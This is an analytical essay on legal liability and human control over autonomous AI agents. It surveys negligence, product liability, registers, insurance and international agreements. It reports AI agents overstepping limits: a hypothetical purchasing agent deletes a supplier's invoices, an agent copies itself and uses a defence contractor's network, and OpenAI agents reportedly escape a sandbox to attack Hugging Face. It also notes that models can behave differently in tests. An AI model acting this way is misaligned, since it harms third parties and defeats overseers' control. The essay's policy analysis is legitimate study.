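In its June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT, Florida pleads negligence, strict liability and public nuisance together, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Lawyers often combine legal theories when they don't know which one a court will accept.

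Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the furniture maker could still argue that it had no reason to expect the harm.

### Product liability

A product liability claimant has to prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, it also covers defective components, and a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that is excessively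 difficult for the claimant to prove for technical reasons, if the claimant has shown that it is likely.

This is a real improvement for consumers, but the sawmill can claim nothing under the directive, which compensates only humans and excludes data used for professional purposes. The sawmill's owner could have claimed if the agent had wiped her family photographs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so businesses in the sawmill's position depend on national law.

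In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. The judge in the Character.AI case let a product liability claim proceed, but the case settled before a final ruling. Even if the agent is a product, the sawmill would usually have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as an agent that asks before editing another company's records. It is also hard to call an agent defective when it did what the customer asked, but in a way nobody wanted.

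### Liability for employees and agents

An employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This rule seems to fit the sawmill case, because the timber agent was trying to save its employer money. It would be less useful if an agent stole computing power to keep itself running, because employers generally don't pay for what employees do purely for their own ends. In 1995 California's highest court excused a hospital on this ground after a technician sexually assaulted a patient.

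The main obstacle is that the rule requires the employee to have committed a wrong. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) points out that an AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so there is no wrong for the employer to pay for. The sawmill can use the rule only if the purchasing manager was careless herself, for example by dismissing a warning about the agent's access.

A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has over the agent. Noam Kolt, whose work Blycha and colleagues discuss, sees a perverse incentive in this rule, because a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less.

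Courts have nevertheless refused to let companies avoid responsibility just because software was involved. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a passenger. The same year, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, which is a legal person, so the court didn't have to decide whether software can commit a wrong.

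### Strict liability

People who keep tigers or use dynamite must pay for any harm that results, however careful they were. An AI's autonomy weakens this rule less than other liability rules, because nobody has to prove what anyone knew or intended. But the rule applies only to activities that courts or legislators have judged dangerous enough, and buying timber is unlikely to qualify.

A legislature could extend the rule. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would make the developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties. The test is whether an adult "of sound mind" who did what the model did would have been negligent or committed an intentional wrong or a crime. Someone who knowingly deleted a supplier's invoices would probably meet that test, so the developer would owe the $200,000 if the bill covered the model and this kind of loss.

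The case for strict liability is that developers know more than judges about which precautions work, and a developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to find them. But Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may stop using agents if they face liability they can't manage or insure. It may also be unfair to make the developer pay for everything, since the furniture maker chose to give the agent that login.

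| Route | What the sawmill must show | Likely result for the $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone omitted a reasonable precaution | The furniture maker pays if it should have restricted the login |
| Product liability, EU | Defect, damage and causation | Nothing, because the claimant is a business |
| Product liability, US | Software is a product and its design was defective | Uncertain |
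| Employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong at work | The furniture maker pays only if the manager was careless |
| Strict liability | The law treats the activity as dangerous | Nothing now; possibly the developer under Rhode Island's bill |

The responsibility gap exists, but it is narrower than the phrase suggests. A victim who has a contract, or can point to a cheap precaution that somebody failed to take, has a reasonable claim under ordinary law. The gap is widest when a carefully deployed agent harms a stranger.

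### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose closing the gap in employer's liability by making the AI agent itself a "legal actor", which has legal duties but no rights. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, had already adopted Oren Etzioni's proposal that an AI system should be subject to every law that applies to its human operator.

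An AI agent can read a statute, work out that a planned step would break it and choose a different step. A duty imposed on a rock would be pointless because a rock can't change what it does, but O'Keefe and colleagues think the agent's ability to do so is enough for a duty to make sense. They agree that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could tell that someone was about to use it for murder. The law would have to attribute acts to the agent itself and set a standard for judging them, but it could do both without letting the agent own property or bring lawsuits.

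Many duties depend on intention. The article argues that software could meet this requirement because intention is largely a matter of function, meaning a plan to bring something about and a disposition to avoid whatever would prevent it. A court could search the timber agent's logs and find its plan to get rid of the invoices without deciding whether the agent experiences anything.

Spanish law can impose duties on entities that are not legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to these *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality). An estate that the heirs have not yet accepted, for instance, can owe tax. But heirs or administrators deal with the tax office on its behalf, whereas an AI agent would have to comply by itself.

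Lawmakers could also use a legal fiction, under which an AI "breaks the law" if a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. Rhode Island's bill works this way. O'Keefe prefers to place real duties on AI, partly because agents will increasingly do things no human could, such as talking to hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memory. A jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The fiction also fails for rules written only for AI, since no human could break them. Finally, he argues that real duties would make employer's liability work, but this argument is weak, as he partly concedes, because a statute could extend the fiction to employers in one sentence.

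Enforcement would mainly target people. The law could treat deploying an agent that doesn't follow the law as negligent in itself, or make anyone who deploys one strictly liable. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest lifting the bar on recovering purely financial losses when an agent acts unlawfully, and letting people cancel contracts that such an agent tricked them into. They want agents tested before deployment in high-risk uses, especially in government, where officials' immunity from lawsuits weakens the threat of later punishment.

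Critics object that talk of an agent's duties weakens human responsibility by drawing attention away from the people who built and used it. The article replies that such talk describes those people's conduct more accurately, as creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that they should have to ensure the agent obeys the law. This is a good answer in principle, but it overlooks a practical danger. In many American states, a jury divides fault among everyone who contributed to a harm, and a defendant may owe only its own share. If the developer persuaded the jury to assign 60% of the fault to the agent, which owns nothing, the sawmill might recover just $80,000 of its $200,000. A statute that gives an agent duties should therefore bar juries from assigning any fault to the agent.

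State bans on AI personhood are another obstacle. Under the orthodox theory that Liebman describes, anything with legal rights *or duties* is a legal person, so Idaho's ban might also forbid treating an AI as a legal actor.

In private disputes like the sawmill's, giving AI agents real duties adds little to a law that makes whoever deploys an agent pay whenever an employer would have to pay for the same act by an employee. Such duties add more inside government, where an agent that refuses an unlawful order prevents a harm that courts might never put right.

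### Tying an agent to a person

A claimant also has to find out whose agent did the damage. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems, which bring in cheap helper agents. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because one of the agents involved has been using a defence contractor's network. The helpers no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

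The article separates "thin" identity, which ties each act to a human, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes each agent as a lasting unit with its own goals. Thin identity is enough for the sawmill, which only needs someone to sue. Thick identity matters if the law is to punish or reward agents themselves. Arbel and colleagues think the law must do this, because owners can't foresee or watch everything an agent does. They propose "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run, in which an act counts as the company's only if it carries a secure digital certificate.

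Even the link between an AI's actions and the company behind it can be missing. According to the attorneys general's letter, OpenAI did not know that its own agent was attacking Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the state's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

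Blycha and colleagues propose a register, in a plan they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They want to prevent two situations: an identifiable company denies responsibility for something it neither ordered nor foresaw, or nobody can find a responsible person at all, perhaps because the company that deployed the agent has dissolved. The plan works roughly as follows:

1. A company registers an agent, names itself as the responsible legal person and receives a digital credential for the agent.
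2. It attaches machine-readable documents that set out what the agent may do.
3. Before each important act, software checks the documents and then allows the act, refuses it or refers it to a person.
4. A log records the act, the version of the documents in force and anyone who gave approval.
5. Every copy or helper that the agent creates gets its own entry, with no more authority than the agent that created it.

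If the timber agent's documents had allowed it to place orders but not edit records, the software would have blocked the deletion. If they had allowed it to "manage supplier accounts", the log would show who approved that wording. Blycha and colleagues admit that a company's documents don't determine what it should have foreseen, so the furniture maker couldn't escape liability to the sawmill by writing them narrowly.

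Countries already require people to register companies, cars and ships. The EU will require registration of high-risk AI systems, but the EU's register won't record what a system does. The proposed register would work only to the extent that other companies turned away unregistered agents. It would do little against an intruder like the one at Hugging Face, which used stolen credentials. The register's public part would omit names, so victims would need a quick way to obtain them.

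Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* rejects any framework designed in advance and would let courts adapt the existing law of agency case by case. Judges learn from real disputes, but companies can settle the most instructive ones, as Character.AI did. Courts also need evidence, so even this approach depends on someone keeping logs.

### What Robodebt shows about records

Blycha and colleagues support their plan with the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then was out of work and on benefits for the other half. The software would count him as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including when he was on benefits, and send him a debt notice. The government raised debts this way against more than 400,000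 people, and a royal commission found in 2023 that the method was unlawful.

The paper draws on research that blames the scheme's problems on the lack of any layer between policy and operation that outsiders could audit. The scheme had no register of sources, no way to escalate doubtful cases and no published criteria for review. Blycha and colleagues argue that an unregistered AI agent likewise leaves everyone it affects with no record of who was responsible or under what authority the agent acted.

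The comparison is only partly right. It was public knowledge that the Australian government ran Robodebt, and the software followed a simple rule with no autonomy. Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. A register would not have stopped a department willing to enter a false statement about its own authority.

The Robodebt royal commission took most of a year to establish which officials had known what. If each debt notice had carried the legal basis for the calculation and the name of the official who approved it, a welfare recipient's lawyer could have challenged both much sooner. Robodebt is therefore better evidence for keeping records that courts and citizens can read than for registering AI agents.

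A legislature could require such records without a national register. It could require anyone who deploys an agent to keep a log of its instructions, permissions and actions that the agent can't alter, and a court could presume against the deployer if the log is missing. The EU's product directive already puts similar pressure on manufacturers that withhold evidence.

### Insurance and compulsory funds

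A judgment for $200,000 is worth little against a furniture maker with $30,000 in the bank. Most countries dealt with this problem for cars by requiring drivers to carry liability insurance, and many also have a fund for victims of uninsured or untraced drivers.

Insurance and a victims' fund for AI agents might work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose businesses run 100,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of doing $200,000 of damage. On average, that makes 100 incidents and $20 million of damage a year, or $200 per agent. An insurer that adds a quarter for its costs and profit would charge $250 per agent. If the owner can't be traced or made to pay in 5% of incidents, a fund for those victims needs $1 million a year, or $10 per agent. Most businesses could easily afford the total of $260 a year per agent.

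This calculation holds only if agents fail independently, as drivers mostly do. But thousands of agents may run on the same model. If one faulty update made 5,000 of them do this damage in the same week, the bill would be $1 billion, or 40 years of premiums. Insurers would need a cap on their liability, and either the developer or the state would have to pay anything above it. Nuclear power has long had such arrangements.

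Insurers also lack accident records for AI like those they use to price car insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued clauses that let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A legal duty to insure achieves little if nobody will sell the policy. Legislators could begin by requiring a modest minimum of cover for agents that can spend money or alter other people's systems.

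The price of insurance could also make companies more careful. An insurer might charge $250 for an agent that can only place orders and $2,000 for one that can edit suppliers' records, which would give the furniture maker a reason to restrict the login before anything went wrong. A flat contribution to a fund gives no such reason, because careful and careless companies pay the same. Blycha and colleagues describe a plan by the law professor Kevin Werbach that would require a surety bond (money that a third party guarantees) at the highest of three levels of registration.

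For that reason, a fund should pay only when there is nobody to sue, and it should be able to recover the money if the owner is found later. A fund also does little to make a human answerable, since it can pay the sawmill in full without anyone explaining what happened. Even after the insurer has paid, a court should be able to make the furniture maker hand over its logs and restrict the agent's access.

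## Whether human-centred law can last alongside highly autonomous AI

A court can order the furniture maker to hand over its logs because people run the court, own the company and elect the legislature that wrote the rule. Every legal limit on AI relies on people having this kind of control over institutions. If AI systems came to do most of the legislating, judging and managing, the limits could all stay in force but protect people much less.

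### AI as subject, user and maker of law

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects advanced AI agents to take on three legal roles. One is as *de facto* subjects of law, because what they do either complies with the law or doesn't, even though the law doesn't treat them as persons. In his example, a startup founder instructs a team of agents and then leaves them alone. One scrapes websites for market research, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. The agents might break a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead an investor.

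AI agents use the law when they buy data under a contract or license a patent. If the data never arrives, an agent has no standing to sue. But websites already let AI agents hire people for jobs the agents can't do, so an agent might pay someone to help it enforce the contract.

Making and enforcing law matters most for human primacy. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written. Kolt also cites plans in the United Arab Emirates and the US Department of Transportation to draft rules with AI, and American federal judges who have used it to research and formulate opinions. An agent that can influence the rules that apply to it could loosen them. Kolt sees an early version of this in Claude's constitution, which credits several Claude models with first-draft text. It is a mild version because Anthropic's staff invited the help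 and decided what to keep.

### Sanctions and the internal point of view

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wants to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" does, caring only about the consequences of breaking it. Lawmakers could threaten an AI agent with deregistration, confiscation, retraining or destruction, but Kolt doubts that this would work. Developers have little reason to build in penalties that would lose them business. People may not be able to disable a system more capable than they are. An agent's motives may also be so unlike a human's that the threat doesn't deter it.

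Kolt's alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Someone who takes what Hart called the internal point of view uses a rule as a standard for judging her own conduct and other people's. A chess player, for instance, thinks it wrong to move a rook diagonally even if her opponent has left the room. An agent with this attitude would obey the law even when unobserved, and would respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt illustrates the need for this attitude with a scenario of Schneier's, in which somebody gives an AI all the world's financial data and laws and tells it to make "maximum profit legally". Some of the loopholes it found might be too complicated for any human to notice, so exploiting them would go unpunished.

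Developers don't know how to build such an agent reliably. Because models can behave differently in tests than in use, an agent that accepts the law and one that imitates acceptance may get the same score. Kolt suggests using AI systems to evaluate each other, and requiring developers to put obedience to law first in documents like Claude's constitution, which doesn't include it among the hard constraints. Both ideas are close to law-following AI. A legislator could reasonably require only reliable obedience, whatever the agent's attitude, but an agent that had only learned to obey familiar rules might do badly in cases nobody foresaw.

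Hart also thought a legal system could exist as long as its officials took the internal point of view, even if everyone else merely obeyed. He called such a society "deplorably sheeplike" and warned that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse. A country in which conscientious AI systems held every office, and people did as they were told, would have a legal system by Hart's test, but its law would not be human-centred.

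### Rules that people cannot follow

Kolt also worries that law could lose the qualities that make rules usable. In the city whose parking code a model revises every night, a driver who parks legally on Monday may get a fine for the same thing on Tuesday, so the law is not stable. If the model records its reasons in a notation it invented, no lawyer can tell her what the rule means. The code might also require her to check forty hazards before stopping, which a driving system could do but she couldn't. And if permission to park changes every second for each car, no public, general rule is left. Kolt would then call the code an exercise of arbitrary power rather than law.

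AI could also solve part of this problem. An app that showed the driver she could stay until six would make even a code revised every night easy to follow. But she would then be obeying the app, with no practical way to check whether it applied the code correctly.

AI could also enforce rules far more completely than people can. Suppose a driver goes slightly over the speed limit 300 times a year, the fine is $100, and the police catch 1% of offences. She pays about $300 a year. If cameras and AI agents catch every offence, she pays $30,000 a year under the same statute. A legislature can fix this by cutting the fine to $1. A system that catches everyone also doesn't single out drivers of one race.

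Kolt's deeper objection is that perfect enforcement would make bad laws harder to change. People have often shown that a law was unjust by breaking it. For example, gay couples who lived together illegally gave their neighbours a reason to doubt the law. Perfect enforcement would punish such people before they could persuade anybody. It would also give great power to whichever government or company directs the agents. Allowing only human officials to decide to prosecute would restore some discretion, though it would be expensive for minor offences.

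Kolt expects humans and AI to reshape law together in the long run. Writers on internet law once hoped that law could control code, but he points out that this plan becomes circular when AI systems write both. He fears that Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems rights could backfire, because companies used their own legal recognition to shape the law in their interests. He wants researchers to work out how to protect human agency but doesn't offer a method. Human primacy can survive joint lawmaking as long as people make the final decision, but not if a law needs the AI's consent.

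### Approving what nobody understands

People can keep final legal authority over legislation but lose control of it in practice. The simplest way this can happen is for AI to draft more law than legislators can read. Suppose a parliament has 400 members who can each read 10,000 pages of draft law a year, for a total of 4 million pages. If ministries send them 200,000 pages, 20 members can read each page. If AI produces 20 million pages and parliament passes them all, at least four in five become law without any member reading them.

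Porto Alegre's councillors unanimously approved their ordinance before the member who submitted it told them that ChatGPT had written it. The text was short and clear, so they could have rejected it. Still, the vote shows that formal approval reveals little about who did the thinking. The experiments on supervisors support this conclusion, since reviewers were about as confident in the work whether they had missed an error or caught one.

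However, legislators were voting for bills they hadn't read long before AI. They rely on specialists, colleagues and lobbyists on opposing sides to warn them about the bad parts. An AI adviser that reads everything could make an ordinary member better informed than she is now. This is a good reply as long as the adviser is independent of the drafter. Kolt notes that most agents will probably run on a handful of base models, and an adviser built on the same model as the drafter may overlook the same faults.

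The limit that helps here is a rule that only humans may make law, and that they must show they understand it. American courts already refuse to enforce criminal statutes that are too vague for ordinary people to understand. A legislature could go further by requiring a minister to explain each AI-drafted rule in public and answer questions without assistance before the rule takes effect. It could also make every such rule lapse after five years unless members renew it. These requirements would slow lawmaking, but a parliament has to accept that if it wants its members to understand the law.

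### Losing to competitors that leave people out

Human control of firms could become rare without anyone deciding against it, because firms that keep people in charge may lose to firms that don't. Suppose two shipping companies start at the same size. Human approval slows one to 5% growth a year, while the other, run by AI, grows 8%. After 25 years the AI-run company is about twice as large as its rival, since (1.08 ÷ 1.05)²⁵ ≈ 2.

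States face the same pressure. In 1913 New Jersey, until then the state where large American companies preferred to incorporate, tightened its company law. Firms moved to Delaware and stayed there even though New Jersey repealed most of the reforms within a few years. Argentina and Delaware now hope to attract companies run by AI. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that the pressure is as strong in the East as in the West because public and private investors are betting that human labour will lose value.

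Two things weaken this argument. First, the rival grows faster only if its AI does better without people, and for much work that needs judgement it doesn't yet. Second, a firm doesn't lose market share by following a rule that its competitors must follow too. Airlines compete on price, for example, but each one pays for a copilot. A strict state can also bind foreign companies by applying its rule to any company that serves customers there, as the GDPR does for firms anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

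The useful legal limit reserves a decision for humans or requires them to supervise the AI, and it applies wherever the affected person lives, whatever country the company is registered in. This works for loans and medicines, because a country can refuse a licence to companies that don't comply, but it doesn't work for war, because a country can't enforce its rules on an enemy this way. A general who thinks the other side's drones decide in milliseconds has a strong reason to stop requiring human approval, and only an agreement with the other side would remove that reason.

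Governments can also exaggerate the rivalry. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warning about AI seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with China.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a failure that needs neither a sudden breakthrough nor hostile AI. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

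1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers.
2. AI takes over these roles one at a time, because each replacement is cheaper or better.
3. An institution that no longer needs people loses less by ignoring them.
4. People who object then have less to bargain with, and losing influence over the economy makes it harder to keep influence over the state.

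In rich countries, roughly half of all tax revenue comes from income tax and social contributions, which people pay largely out of their wages. A government funded by taxes from data centres could keep running even if people stopped working, and perhaps even if they stopped consenting to its rule.

The same could happen to the legal system. In a passage that Kolt quotes, Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could become incomprehensible to humans, who would then no longer take part in it as autonomous agents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a related path, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic needs. No single system or event causes this harm, so an off-switch wouldn't stop it. Preventing it depends in large part on how a society adopts AI and provides for people.

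The closest historical evidence comes from oil-rich countries. Many governments that live on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, although political scientists dispute how much of this is due to the oil. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place first. There is also evidence that rulers are restrained by needing people to carry out their orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that obedient machines would have carried out, and the coup collapsed.

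*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The criticism has some force, because mass unemployment would reduce the spending that pays for AI and enrage voters long before anyone took away their votes. Pensioners are also a counterexample, since most do no paid work but politicians still court them.

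But pensioners are powerful because somebody counts their votes honestly and officials carry out the result. If AI systems did both jobs, the pensioners would depend on whoever controlled those systems. The objections show that disempowerment can be avoided, but not that it will be avoided without deliberate effort.

Rules reserving offices for humans would help most, above all in the army, the police, the courts and the bodies that run elections. They would help mainly because a government that needs thousands of people to carry out an order has to worry that they will refuse, rather than because humans are more accurate. Denying AI the right to own property would also keep its earnings in human hands, but possibly in very few. Money alone is a weaker protection, because a government can cut payments. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor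 cut it by about half.

### Whether law can reach autonomous AI at all

Veitch thinks all such remedies rest on a misplaced faith in regulation. He argues that AI companies first grow by lawful means, using loopholes, investment and trade secrets, a practice he calls "venture legalism". Their products then begin to act in ways that the law can't classify. An illegal act breaks a legal rule that applies to it, while an "a-legal" act is one to which no rule can apply. A court can decide whether copying a novelist's books to train a model is legal. But Veitch thinks the later decisions of an autonomous agent built on that model are neither legal nor illegal, because the agent is not a legal person and sanctions don't influence it. He thinks dictatorships are as helpless as democracies, since both weaken themselves by building AI into their basic functions.

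The argument about classification doesn't fully support Veitch's conclusion. A dog isn't a legal person either, and the law governs it through its keeper. The furniture maker's agent was in the same position. The law fails only when it can't reach a keeper, as in Veitch's best example, agents that run on a blockchain, control their own funds and belong to nobody in particular.

Tornado Cash is a program that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't trace it, and parts of it run on a blockchain where nobody can alter them. The US Treasury sanctioned it, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that the sanctions law did not cover the unalterable code, because nobody could own it and so it was not property. That is close to what Veitch predicts. However, the government could still prosecute a person who built the program, and in 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers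 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

Optimists point out that institutions have already adapted to one kind of powerful artificial entity, the company. Britain made companies easy to form in 1844 and gave their owners limited liability in 1855. The United States passed its first federal competition law in 1890. It did not require companies to disclose their finances to investors until 1933, after the stock market had crashed. The adaptation took most of a century and usually followed a disaster, and companies lobbied over the rules throughout. Kolt calls the law's record with companies mixed.

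AI is harder to control by law than companies were, because courts could always jail a company's managers and companies did not double their abilities every few months. It is also easier in one way, because legislators already have registers, audits, licences and compulsory insurance. Advanced AI also needs chips, electricity and large buildings, all of which are in some country's territory. This favours the optimists for as long as the biggest systems need large data centres and somebody identifiable runs them.

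Veitch is more convincing on dependence. He quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the software company wanted to become "the US government's central operating system". A tax office that can't work without one supplier's AI can't credibly threaten to fine or replace that supplier, whatever the statute allows. The test proposed for hospitals, running for a day without their AI system, would be at least as useful for ministries.

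### What governments have agreed

Since competition between states is the problem national law is least able to solve, much depends on international agreement. Governments produced several texts on human control in autumn 2026.

The President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September 2026, with signatures from leaders of 20 countries, including Germany, Singapore and South Africa, and from the president of the European Commission. It states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The signatories also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of ability. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the published list of signatories.

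On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

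The best clause in the Paris Call commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being used internally. Like California's vetoed shutdown rule, the clause doesn't cover copies that other people have downloaded. Developers promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the pledge lacks enforcement power. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed, so the pledge does almost nothing about the race between the two leading AI powers. Google and Meta didn't sign either.

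Britain hopes to bring both of them in. It holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the "Manchester Compact" that Andy Burnham wants the group to agree. It has four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
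- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could fairly easily become enforceable duties, but the fourth is a hope. The first requires that AI be controllable, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that for the most capable systems. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

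The G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Britain has no general AI statute, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing one. Waiting for agreement protects British firms from being the only ones under a strict rule, but Britain would be more persuasive if it had already tested such a rule at home. Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, had asked the AI minister in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in.

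On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN has the widest membership of any forum, but its talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty.

Only the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a treaty. Its 2024 framework convention on AI requires the states that join to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide oversight, accountability and remedies. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed in 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect. It exempts activities that protect national security and lets each state decide how to deal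 with private companies, so its duties are weakest for armies and AI developers.

| Text | Who is behind it | Most concrete commitment | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Council of Europe; open to other states | Oversight, accountability and remedies | Yes, for states that ratify it |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | None; asks for mandatory testing and an international institution | No |
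| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Shutdown mechanisms, also for internal use | No |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | António Guterres | None; asks for a framework within a year | No |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Britain | Four guardrails, with standards to follow | Not yet agreed |

Hostile states can still make binding agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Cold War, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China have a similar common interest. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in one country could do damage in both, so each has a reason to want the other to be able to shut its systems down. They would need an agreement that each could check. Inspectors can find a large data centre and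 watch a shutdown test, but they can't easily see a new training method or what an army runs on its own servers. A first agreement could therefore cover shutdown tests at the largest civilian data centres.
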